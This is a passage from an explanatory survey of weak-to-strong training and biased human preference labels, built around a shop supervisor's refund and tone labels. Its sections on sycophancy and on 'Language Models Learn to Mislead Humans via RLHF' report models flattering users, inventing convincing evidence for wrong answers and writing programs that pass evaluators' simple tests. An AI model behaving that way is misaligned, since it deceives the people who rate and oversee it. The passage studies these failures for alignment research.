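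| Picks either greeting | Answers vary without a pattern | Give it little weight and decide on other grounds, such as clarity |
| Chooses the warm reply but scores the brisk one higher | A steady answer to each question, but different answers | Treat the matter as undecided and ask the supervisor to weigh both replies |
| Approves a reply without reading it | An answer that makes no sense given the text | Discard it and fix the task |
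| Marks 14 days as correct | The same answer every time | Keep the wish for accuracy and correct the fact |
| Rejects replies that use first names | The same answer every time | Follow it, even without a reason |

Consistency helps screen out non-attitudes but not false beliefs, as the last two rows show. It can also mislead when two people understand the task differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting, each can label consistently while answering a different question.

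Inconsistent labels can also be worth keeping. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one reply in 75% of contexts, a lead of about 1.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula, may have a weak preference worth learning. Whether the student should learn from the inconsistency depends on what explains the other 25%. The student should learn a preference for brisk replies when the customer is in a hurry, but not a tendency to pick them when they appear on the left.

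Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking for labels that express no preference by showing each person 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that the cheapest version would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. Repeats alone can't distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference, so they also suggest rewording some items, which takes more work.

Constructed preferences pose a further problem when a capable student can question its supervisor. If the student knows that asking for a choice favours the warm reply and asking for scores favours the brisk one, it can get either answer by deciding how to ask. The supervisor's labels can't determine which way of asking is right, so the trainer and the supervisor would need to agree on the method before the student starts asking.

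## Which labeling errors strong students copy in controlled experiments

Experimenters can count the errors a student copies only if they know which labels are wrong. That is hard with people's values, so most experiments use small models as supervisors and ask questions with known answers. Burns and colleagues ran the founding experiment on pretrained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

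### The founding experiment

For each language task, the researchers split the data in half. A small model trained on the correct labels for the first half and then labeled the second half. A larger model trained on the small model's labels. The 22 tasks consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is right or whether a text is positive. Guessing would score 50%.

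Most of these gold labels concern facts or language. Four of the tasks come from ETHICS, a collection of moral judgments such as whether an excuse is valid. But Burns and colleagues hid the dataset names in their plots, so readers can't tell how the moral tasks compared with the rest. A small model that gets science questions wrong is more like the supervisor who misremembers the refund limit than the one who changes their mind about warm replies.

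Students beat their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes. On the language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best move, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. Larger chess students recovered a smaller share. Results were worst on chat preferences. Using a chain of models, each labeling data for the next larger one, improved the chess results but did little for the language tasks.

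The task may have been easy for the students because their pretraining text probably contained similar questions with good answers. To check, the researchers used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise a classifier built on a newer model pretrained on unlabeled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 42%. So a student can beat its supervisor even if its pretraining never included the answers.

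### Letting the student disagree

Ordinary training rewards a student for matching every label, right or wrong. Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student toward a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learns mainly from the labels at first and relies more on its own answers later.

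Suppose the supervisor in the shop thinks there is only a 10% chance that the reply quoting 30 days is better. Ordinary training pulls the student toward 0.1. If the student currently says 0.6, which rounds to 1, and α is 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, and training pushes the student further from the supervisor's mistake. But the method strengthens whichever way the student already leans. If the student had said 0.4, which rounds to 0, the target would be 0.025, and the student would end up more confident in the mistake than its supervisor.

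With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes". That threshold suits balanced tasks but would need adjusting where one answer is much more common.

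The method helps only if the student's own leaning is better than the label. That is plausible for refunds if the student has read the policy. For replies that use first names, the student probably leans toward what most people like, so the method could override the supervisor's real dislike of such replies.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests an unusual personal preference. The researchers pretended to like poems about the sun and built pairs in which the better poem was always the one that contained the word "sun". A large Llama model, told only to judge which poem was better and given no labels, did no better than random guessing. A student can't learn from pretraining which unusual preference its supervisor holds, so it needs labels to learn it.

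Even on questions of fact, a student's own judgment can track the wrong feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels or only labels from an easier task. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead, because that feature stood out more to the model. No method was reliable across the tests. The confidence loss uses labels for the task itself, which should help it find the right feature, but later in training it also relies on the student's own judgment.

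*Trust Functions* (2026) proposes a more selective approach, which uses a model's internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust.

### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues also measured how often students gave the same answers as their supervisors on test questions. After ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student copies some errors. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%. Even if the student agrees with every correct answer, it must also agree with wrong answers on 15% of questions. The supervisor is wrong on 30%, so the student has copied at least half of its mistakes.

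When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping when accuracy peaked, instead of when the student best matched the weak labels, would have raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 points, or by about 5 points with the confidence loss, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

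The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, agreement even fell below the student's accuracy. For yes-or-no questions,

agreement − student's accuracy = supervisor's error rate × (2q − 1)

where q is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies. Agreement below accuracy therefore means that the student copied fewer than half of them.

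More surprisingly, larger students copied a smaller share of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models when data is limited. The result does not necessarily contradict Demski's argument that a wider gap between student and supervisor eventually leads to more copying, because that argument assumes unlimited labels.

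They also warn that human errors may be easier to copy, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The students in these experiments were not pretrained to predict a small language model's errors.

A student that copies an error in its answers may still represent the right answer internally. The researchers tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a probe trained on correct labels scored 72% on the original pretrained model and 78% on the same model after it was trained on weak labels. The 78% was noticeably better than the weakly trained model's own answers, while training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract, though the probe still needed correct labels to extract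 them.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues varied the label errors directly, because the sizes of the two models don't determine what kind of errors the labels contain. In three of their tests, a mid-sized language model turned each science question into a long list of numbers, called features. The supervisor was a simple classifier that received only the first part of the list. The student was the same kind of classifier but received the whole list, so it could reproduce all the supervisor's answers, right and wrong, by ignoring the extra features.

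In the first test, the student trained on about 13,000 of this supervisor's labels. It gained little and agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. In the second, the researchers randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was only as accurate as the supervisor's. The student became far more accurate than these labels because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. In the third, they randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that saw 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips, removing the random errors but keeping the reproducible ones.

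A fourth test, on the language tasks, made copying as easy as possible by ending each prompt with a sentence stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The student could match the label by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though the method still helped on several tasks.

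| Errors in the labels | What the student did | Closest case in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible from the student's features | Gained little | A late-shift habit, when the student can see the hour |
| Random flips, same accuracy | Gained a lot | Random wavering between warm and brisk |
| Reproducible errors plus random flips | Removed the flips and kept the rest | A supervisor who wavers and also has a late-shift habit |
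| Any, with the label written in the prompt | Gained almost nothing | A labeling tool that adds the supervisor's opinion to the text |

The mixed case is the closest to a real person who rates replies all day, who will sometimes waver for no reason and will also have habits that depend on the hour, the length of the reply or its position on the screen. In the label formula, the wavering corresponds to the random flips, e, and the habits to the reproducible errors, d. If the student has access to what a habit depends on, the result suggests that it will learn the habit without the wavering.

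A student like this can still earn a respectable PGR without correcting any systematic errors. Suppose the supervisor's settled answers are right 70% of the time, and random slips flip 20% of their labels. The labels are then right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. A student that removes every slip but copies every settled error scores 70%. If the ceiling model scores 86%, the student's PGR is 8/24, or 33%.

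The classifier is an imperfect analogy for a person because its reproducible errors came from missing features, whereas the late-shift labels conflict with what the supervisor would choose on reflection. But ordinary training can't distinguish these two kinds of error, since both reach the student as patterns in the labels.

In another set of tests, Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and flipped the labels on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, or the questions where the ceiling model was least or most sure. PGR varied widely depending on which labels they flipped. Students fitted the errors on long prompts much faster than they fitted a real weak model's errors, as Yudkowsky's argument about compactly describable errors would predict. With random flips, the students often kept improving throughout training.

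In simulations by Li and Cai, a supervisor's accuracy also predicted its value to the student less well when its errors were patterned. The correlation was 0.34 with patterned errors, compared with 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions.

### Confident errors where the supervisor was unsure

A student can also go wrong where its supervisor gives it little guidance. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) studied this with two datasets of human preferences between AI replies, mainly about harmlessness. These preferences are closer to values than answers to science questions are. A weaker Llama model learned from one third of the human labels, then relabeled the second third to train a stronger Llama model. The researchers tested both models on the last third.

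They scored each model's confidence from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainty in the reply that people preferred. They then calculated the share of the strong model's errors where its confidence was below 0.25 and the weak model's was between 0.25 and 0.75. They call this "blind-spot deception", but it measures only confidence and doesn't show that a model intended to deceive anyone.

| How the weak model trained | How the strong model trained | First dataset (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Second dataset (HH-RLHF) |
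|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred replies | Imitating preferred replies | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitating preferred replies | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitating preferred replies | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

In every comparison, the share was higher when the strong model trained by reinforcement learning than when it trained by imitation. When both models trained by reinforcement learning, the share was higher on the first dataset but lower on the second than when only the strong model did. Among strong models that trained by imitation, the share was slightly higher on both datasets when the weak model had trained by reinforcement learning. Across the eight settings, the share rose with the spread of the strong model's confidence scores (rank correlation 0.93). The definition of a confident error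 partly explains this, since a model whose scores all lie near 0.5 can't make one. Osooli and colleagues treat the correlations as exploratory because they had only eight settings, all with Llama models.

The measure leaves out confident mistakes that both models share, so it would miss a copied false belief like the 14-day refund limit. It captures cases where the supervisor barely favours one reply but the student becomes sure of the wrong one. Labels that record only the preferred reply could contribute to this, because they omit how unsure the supervisor was. Some of these items may also be close calls, in which case the student's "error" is a disagreement with a label that the annotator might not give again.

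### Biases planted on purpose

The most direct test is to give the supervisor a known bias and see whether the student copies it. Liu and colleagues, whose theory of misleading backgrounds appeared earlier, ran this test with images. In one dataset, the type of bird usually matched the background, and only 5% of the supervisor's training images broke the pattern. They built another dataset by pairing cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes.

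Students still outperformed these biased supervisors on all four datasets when both had trained on equally unbalanced images. The researchers tested retraining on a student's most confident examples only when either the student or the supervisor had balanced images and the other had unbalanced ones. In those cases, retraining raised accuracy on the worst-affected group by an average of 21% for birds, 8% for cats and dogs, and 4% for a set of faces in which age usually predicted gender, compared with students that weren't retrained. These accuracy figures don't measure how many of the supervisor's biased answers the students copied. The students trained only a final layer on fixed features, so they had less freedom to copy their supervisors than a model that trains all its layers.

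In the theory, a student gains more when it represents the background differently from its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied a related question, whether similarity between supervisor and student before training predicts the gain, using 12 pairs of language models and 15 of the original language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the gain depends on how well the two models' knowledge complements each other, as well as on accuracy. A student that would have made the same mistake as its supervisor anyway is unlikely to correct it.

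Patterned errors aren't always worse than random ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) compared students trained on a medical image model's labels with students trained on correct labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same error rate. The students were smaller than the labeler, so this wasn't weak-to-strong training, but the comparison isolates the effect of the kind of error. Students trained on the model's labels had a lower AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, by 0.09 to 0.11 on tissue slides and 0.08 to 0.20 on skin images. On chest X-rays with 15 possible labels, their AUC was 0.03 to 0.04 higher.

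Xu and colleagues attribute the exception to the labeler's distinction between normal and abnormal X-rays, which was crude but still carried information about many related diseases. Similarly, a supervisor who confused considerate replies with merely polite ones would make systematic errors but still teach a student something about considerateness.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) builds the bias into the rewards and tells the student about it. In one experiment, a language model sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and has to say whether the answer is correct. The simulated evaluator has a suggestibility score s between 0 and 1.5. When the user is wrong, the model earns 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. When s exceeds 1, agreeing earns more points, so a model trained with that evaluator alone should learn to agree with users who are wrong.

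Each training prompt also carries a label describing how suggestible the evaluator is. The hypothesis is that the model will learn to connect the flattery with the label, so a label describing a strict evaluator will make it more accurate after deployment. In a companion experiment on bias, models trained this way followed the labels more consistently than models trained with shuffled labels, and did best under a deployment label held out from training.

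The shop could mark every comparison with the supervisor's shift and later ask the student to reply as if it were morning. The student could then set aside a visible habit instead of copying it. Someone would still have to decide that the morning labels are the right ones, and the method wouldn't help with the refund error unless someone already knew that the supervisor was mistaken.

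## Whether reward models copy human rating biases

Human raters bring their own biases to the labels. The three that researchers have studied most are favouring replies that agree with the user, replies that are long, and replies that sound confident. All three are regular and easy to describe, so by Yudkowsky's argument a model trained on the ratings should learn them.

Whether such a label is an error depends on why the rater gave it. In the shop, each bias could come from any part of the label formula except random error:

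| What the supervisor favours | As a false belief (b) | As a distortion (d) | As a taste they would endorse (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Shares the customer's mistake about refunds | Knows the customer is wrong but shrinks from the correction | Wants a justified complaint acknowledged |
| Length | Assumes that a longer reply contains more facts | Is impressed by bulk, and would admit it on reflection | Wants every step of a return explained |
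| Confident tone | Takes certainty as a sign of accuracy | Is irritated by honest hesitation | Wants a plain answer when the policy is plain |

A reward model receives the same label in all three cases. If a trainer removes every label that favours agreement or length, they will also remove some of the supervisor's real preferences.

### Flattery in human ratings

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of the truth. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons, using 23 features such as truthfulness. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, although no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about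 six percentage points. People were also more likely to choose truthful replies.

In a second test, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the flattering reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also usually chose the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

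The crowd-workers couldn't look anything up, so many of their wrong choices probably came from factual errors rather than a taste for flattery. The flattering replies were also unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts at each. And a bare correction may lose partly because it explains nothing.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to grade how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more than the other reply, minus the share in which it agreed less.

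| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF (crowd-workers) | Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment is thus a preference for agreeing with people who are right, which belongs in v. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could still learn from these correct labels to reward agreement in general. It would then have a bias that its raters lack.

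### How training amplifies a small lean

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward model increases flattery. In the idealised version of RLHF they analyse, training reweights the replies a model would already give:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly training favors high-reward replies. Suppose a customer wrongly writes that the refund limit is 14 days, and the model agrees in 20% of its replies. If every agreeing reply scores 0.5 more than every correcting one, training with β = 4 multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, raising the agreement rate to 65%. Yet under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.5 difference in score means that raters prefer agreement in only 62% of comparisons. A model that agreed just 1% of the time before training would reach only 7%, so high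 initial confidence in the correct fact gives partial protection.

With gentle training, agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. With stronger training, the highest scores matter more than the average. Suppose all correcting replies score 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and 10% score 5. Agreeing replies average only 0.5, so gentle training makes them rarer. Once the training strength β passes about 0.3, the replies scoring 5 become common enough to push agreement above its starting level.

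The reward model learns the gap in scores from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly, agreeing replies score higher on average when the raters' average log-odds of choosing them are positive. A strong preference can outweigh many weak ones. If raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs and 5% of the time on the rest, the average log-odds are −0.11 and correcting replies score higher on average.

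Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using prompts that each contained a false belief. They had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt, and on roughly 30–40% of prompts the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies increased, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. This supports the account of amplification, but the test didn't compare the reward models with the ratings they were trained on, so it can't show that the raters also favored agreement.

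They also conjecture that flattery is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, because that person shares the prompt's mistakes. Chatbot Arena users rate replies to their own prompts, and they had the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This is only a hint, because the three datasets differ in many other ways.

A chatbot may flatter users for reasons other than biased ratings, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models at each stage of training on three measures of flattery. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In all nine, the model had already reached at least 92% of its later score by the end of the previous stage, in which it learned from example conversations.

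Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving way to a user's objection have different origins. Models with only pretraining already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when a user objected, whereas every model with later training gave way more often. Some of those models had trained only on example conversations, so preference ratings can't fully explain why models give way to objections either.

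### Length and confident tone

Reward models can also exaggerate a bias or acquire one that people don't share. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. People and reward models then judged the same pairs of replies. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model liked them (+0.36).

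The reward models preferred the padded reply in 60.1% of pairs and the list in 89.5%. They seem to have copied the preference for lists faithfully, since people liked lists about as much as they did. But they seem to have exaggerated the preference for jargon. In their training data, people chose the reply with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one reply contained any, yet on the rewritten pairs the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Jargon in ordinary replies may accompany real expertise, and a reward model that learns to reward jargon will reward it even when the expertise is missing.

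Some of the bias may not come from ratings, since Wu's reward model favoured long replies even after random swaps removed all information about which reply was better.

Reward models chose flattering replies about as often as people did, roughly half the time, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Choosing at random would have produced disagreement on 50%. A reward model can evidently match how often people favour a feature without learning when they favour it.

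A fair test for length bias has to allow for people who want detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses maths problems, whose correct answers can be short or long, and checks whether a reward model picks the correct answer over a wrong one equally often in both cases. Under this test, a rater can like full explanations, but length alone should never make the model choose a wrong answer.

Evidence on confident tone is less direct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier research in which raters approved flawed replies that sounded assertive. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that expressed confidence can increase when trainers penalize length. They trained a small Llama model against a public reward model and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (word fragments). The replies became shorter,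 but the model also expressed more confidence and got more open-ended factual questions wrong. Without the penalty, neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed.

Their explanation is that length and confidence both tend to go with high scores, so when training can no longer raise the score through length, it does so through confidence. The experiment shows that training with this reward model encouraged a confident tone, but it doesn't measure how much people favour one.

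### Approval without accuracy

Wen and colleagues studied whether training on human approval makes models better at seeming right than at being right. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Three to five people had worked out the correct answers to the story questions without a time limit, and the researchers checked the programs with a large set of tests.

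| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | General reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Story questions | Reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence for them. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests of their own, which wrong programs often passed.

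A later reanalysis casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the reward models for the story questions never saw the story. The model that answered the questions saw only the beginning, which in about 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

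Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story explains most of the gain. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. People did approve more wrong answers from the original models, but that experiment is weak evidence that a reward model given the full story would have trained them to mislead.

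The reanalysis also shows that a reward model without access to the story can judge only how an argument sounds. A supervisor who compares two replies about refunds without seeing the policy has the same limitation.

This is why extra time or information exposes factual errors. A supervisor who reads the policy will change the refund labels. If they still prefer the reply that agrees with a mistaken customer, the preference could come from a distortion or a real wish to be kind, but not from a false belief about refunds. Supplying the fact is a cleaner test than allowing more time, because a person with more time may also read more carefully or change their mind about tone.

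### Changes within one rater

The supervisor's late-shift habit is a bias that depends on the rater's condition. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose an audit for such biases. They define rater state as a person's current emotions, attention and self-regulation, which can shift over weeks of stressful or distressing work.

In their model, if a share f of the labels comes from people in a shifted state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain reply by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, who choose comforting replies 15 percentage points more often. A pair that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47, so the reward model scores the comforting reply 0.12 higher. That difference is small, but by the amplification formula, training with β = 10 would more than triple the odds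 of the comforting reply.

Hiring more raters who work under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, and it adds little precision. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

All these figures are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no measurements of strain in people who compare AI replies. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. They predict that strained raters will prefer immediate comfort to early advice, and that this preference will grow as raters see more disturbing content. Testing that prediction requires company records of what each rater saw and when.

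Outsiders could carry out another part of the proposed audit, which is to compare how published models reply to distressed and neutral users. But a company might have designed its model to be comforting, so outsiders can't infer the raters' condition from the replies alone. And if strain did change the ratings, the change might not be an error, because a distressed rater may see a value in comfort that a rested one overlooks.

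### Instructions, experts and corrections

Better instructions can probably reduce some biases. Community Alignment's annotators showed almost no overall preference for agreement, which suggests that it matters who the raters are and what they are asked. The Claude 2 reward model also selected more truthful replies when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful replies before the conversation. But instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria. Training on criteria that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training on criteria that played them down.

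An expert on the shop's policies would correct the refund labels. Experts can still accept persuasive errors, since the people who approved more wrong programs in the study by Wen and colleagues were experienced Python programmers. The expert also wouldn't know from expertise alone what this supervisor finds considerate, so using an expert instead would replace the supervisor's tastes as well as their false beliefs.

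Correcting the reward model has had mixed results. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the losing reply had one of the five exaggerated features. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models hadn't favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so the added training overcorrected.

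Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that is just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. To apply it, a trainer needs a reliable detector of agreement and must know which beliefs are false. The shop can tell the trainer which beliefs about refunds are false.

A correction that appears to work may have moved the bias to another feature, as the length penalty did. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on corrections and found that none reported enough evidence to rule this out. They also proved that no score on a fixed set of test replies can show whether the bias has moved, even if the tester knows the true value of every reply. To find out, a trainer has to optimise a model against the corrected reward and then check its new replies for changes in other features, such as confidence and flattery.

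Somebody therefore has to name the bias before correcting it, and the other features before checking them. Raters can't supply a complete list because they may not know what sways them. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice.

The supervisor's tacit preference for considerate replies makes length bias even harder to correct. Suppose the reward model scores considerate replies 0.5 points higher than their rivals, and they run 50 tokens longer. A penalty of one point per 100 tokens would cancel that lead, and the supervisor can't warn the trainer in advance because they don't know which features make a reply considerate. They might still notice the loss if the trainer showed them unlabeled replies from before and after the correction and asked which they preferred.

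## Weak-to-strong training on preference data

In weak-to-strong experiments on preferences, the gold labels usually come from a large group of raters. A student that scores well has therefore recovered that group's standard, which may differ from what any single supervisor values.

Burns and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, using the comparisons OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT's reward models as gold labels. Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the two models were fairly close in size. Using a chain of models, which had helped with chess, made no difference.

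As on the language tasks, students much larger than their supervisors often peaked early and then got worse. With preference data, this happened well before the end of the first pass through the training set, so they had seen no pair more than once and could not have been memorising individual labels.

Before training the student on the weak labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of every reply in the comparisons, including those that raters had ranked last, without showing it the rankings. This did raise PGR, by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping training at the peak, which again takes gold labels to find, brought PGR to 30–40%. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, which could have given the student extra help.

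Burns and colleagues left open why preferences were harder than other tasks. People often contradict themselves when they rate replies, but the random errors this adds to the test labels can't lower PGR on their own. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling model would score 60%, 70% and 80% against error-free labels. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, the scores become 55%, 60% and 65%, and PGR is still 0.5. But the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model has halved, so an error of the same size in a measured score distorts PGR twice as much.

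If raters share a habit of favouring padded replies, the ceiling model scores higher for learning to favour padding too, and a student that ignores padding has a lower performance gap recovered (PGR).

### When a weak model's labels beat people's

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, objected to measuring success by accuracy on human preference labels, because those labels are unreliable. They instead compared students by having a separate reward model score the replies they wrote after training. A model with only 125 million parameters learned from half of the crowd-workers' comparisons in HH-RLHF and labeled the other half. One student trained on the small model's labels and another on the crowd-workers' labels for the same pairs.

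The students trained on weak labels did as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better. A 13-billion-parameter student, for example, scored 6.91 on average with weak labels and 6.69 with human ones. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of students' replies to 100 prompts, each kind won about half the time. Using a much larger supervisor made little difference, and labels from GPT-4 led to a slightly lower score than labels from the small model.

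The small model agreed with the crowd-workers on 60.6% of pairs. Where they disagreed, the separate reward model scored the small model's choice higher 44.3% of the time. In one case, a user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The small model chose a reply that listed kale, broccoli and other vegetables, while the crowd-worker chose one that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. The reward model scored the list 6.82 and the clarifying question 3.25.

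The crowd-worker may have made a mistake, or may like an assistant that checks what people mean before answering. The reward model scores the list higher in either case. The experiment shows that weak labels can produce replies that another model rates highly, but it can't show that the students learned what the crowd-workers wanted.

Tao and Li also trained a student only on pairs where the small model's label differed from the crowd-workers' label. That student still scored 1.79 higher than the untrained model, compared with 2.61 higher for a student trained on all the weak labels. Part of the gain probably came from imitating the chosen replies, which teaches a model to answer like an assistant even if the rejected reply was better.

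Many of the disagreements were also close calls. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same pair ten times, its most common answer came up 84% of the time on pairs where the small model and the crowd-worker agreed, but only 66% of the time where they disagreed. On the close calls, some crowd-workers may have had no real preference for a student to recover.

### How automated researchers closed the gap

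In Anthropic's April 2026 study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days searching for better training methods, sharing results and code, at a cost of about $18,000. They raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) to 0.97, from the 0.23 that people had reached by tuning four existing methods.

The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. The gold labels for training the supervisor and for part of the test came from two public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The rest of the test used two benchmarks for reward models, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

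The agents' methods differ mainly in how they choose which weak labels to trust.

| Method | PGR | How it treats the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency search | 0.93 | Gives more weight to labels that match a pattern found in the student's activations |
| Estimated error rates | 0.78 | Combines each label with the student's own view |
| Agreement among neighbours | 0.75 | Keeps the half that best fit the student's grouping of similar items |
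| Confident labels first | 0.68 | Starts with the half of which the supervisor is surest, then uses all of them |
| Learnable labels | 0.62 | Softens labels that the student barely learns to predict |

The first method shows the student each pair in both orders and looks for a pattern in its activations that reverses when the order does. This step needs no labels, and the supervisor's labels then indicate which end of the pattern means "better". After training on the most trusted labels, the method adjusts the student to make its answers confident and consistent:

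score = (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the student's probability that the first reply is better, and p′ is the probability it gives to whichever reply comes first after the swap. A student that gives 0.9 and then 0.15 scores 0.76, while one that gives 0.9 both times because it favours whichever reply comes first scores only 0.16. The method can remove a position habit that the student has copied from its supervisor, but not the late-shift habit, because swapping the replies doesn't change the hour.

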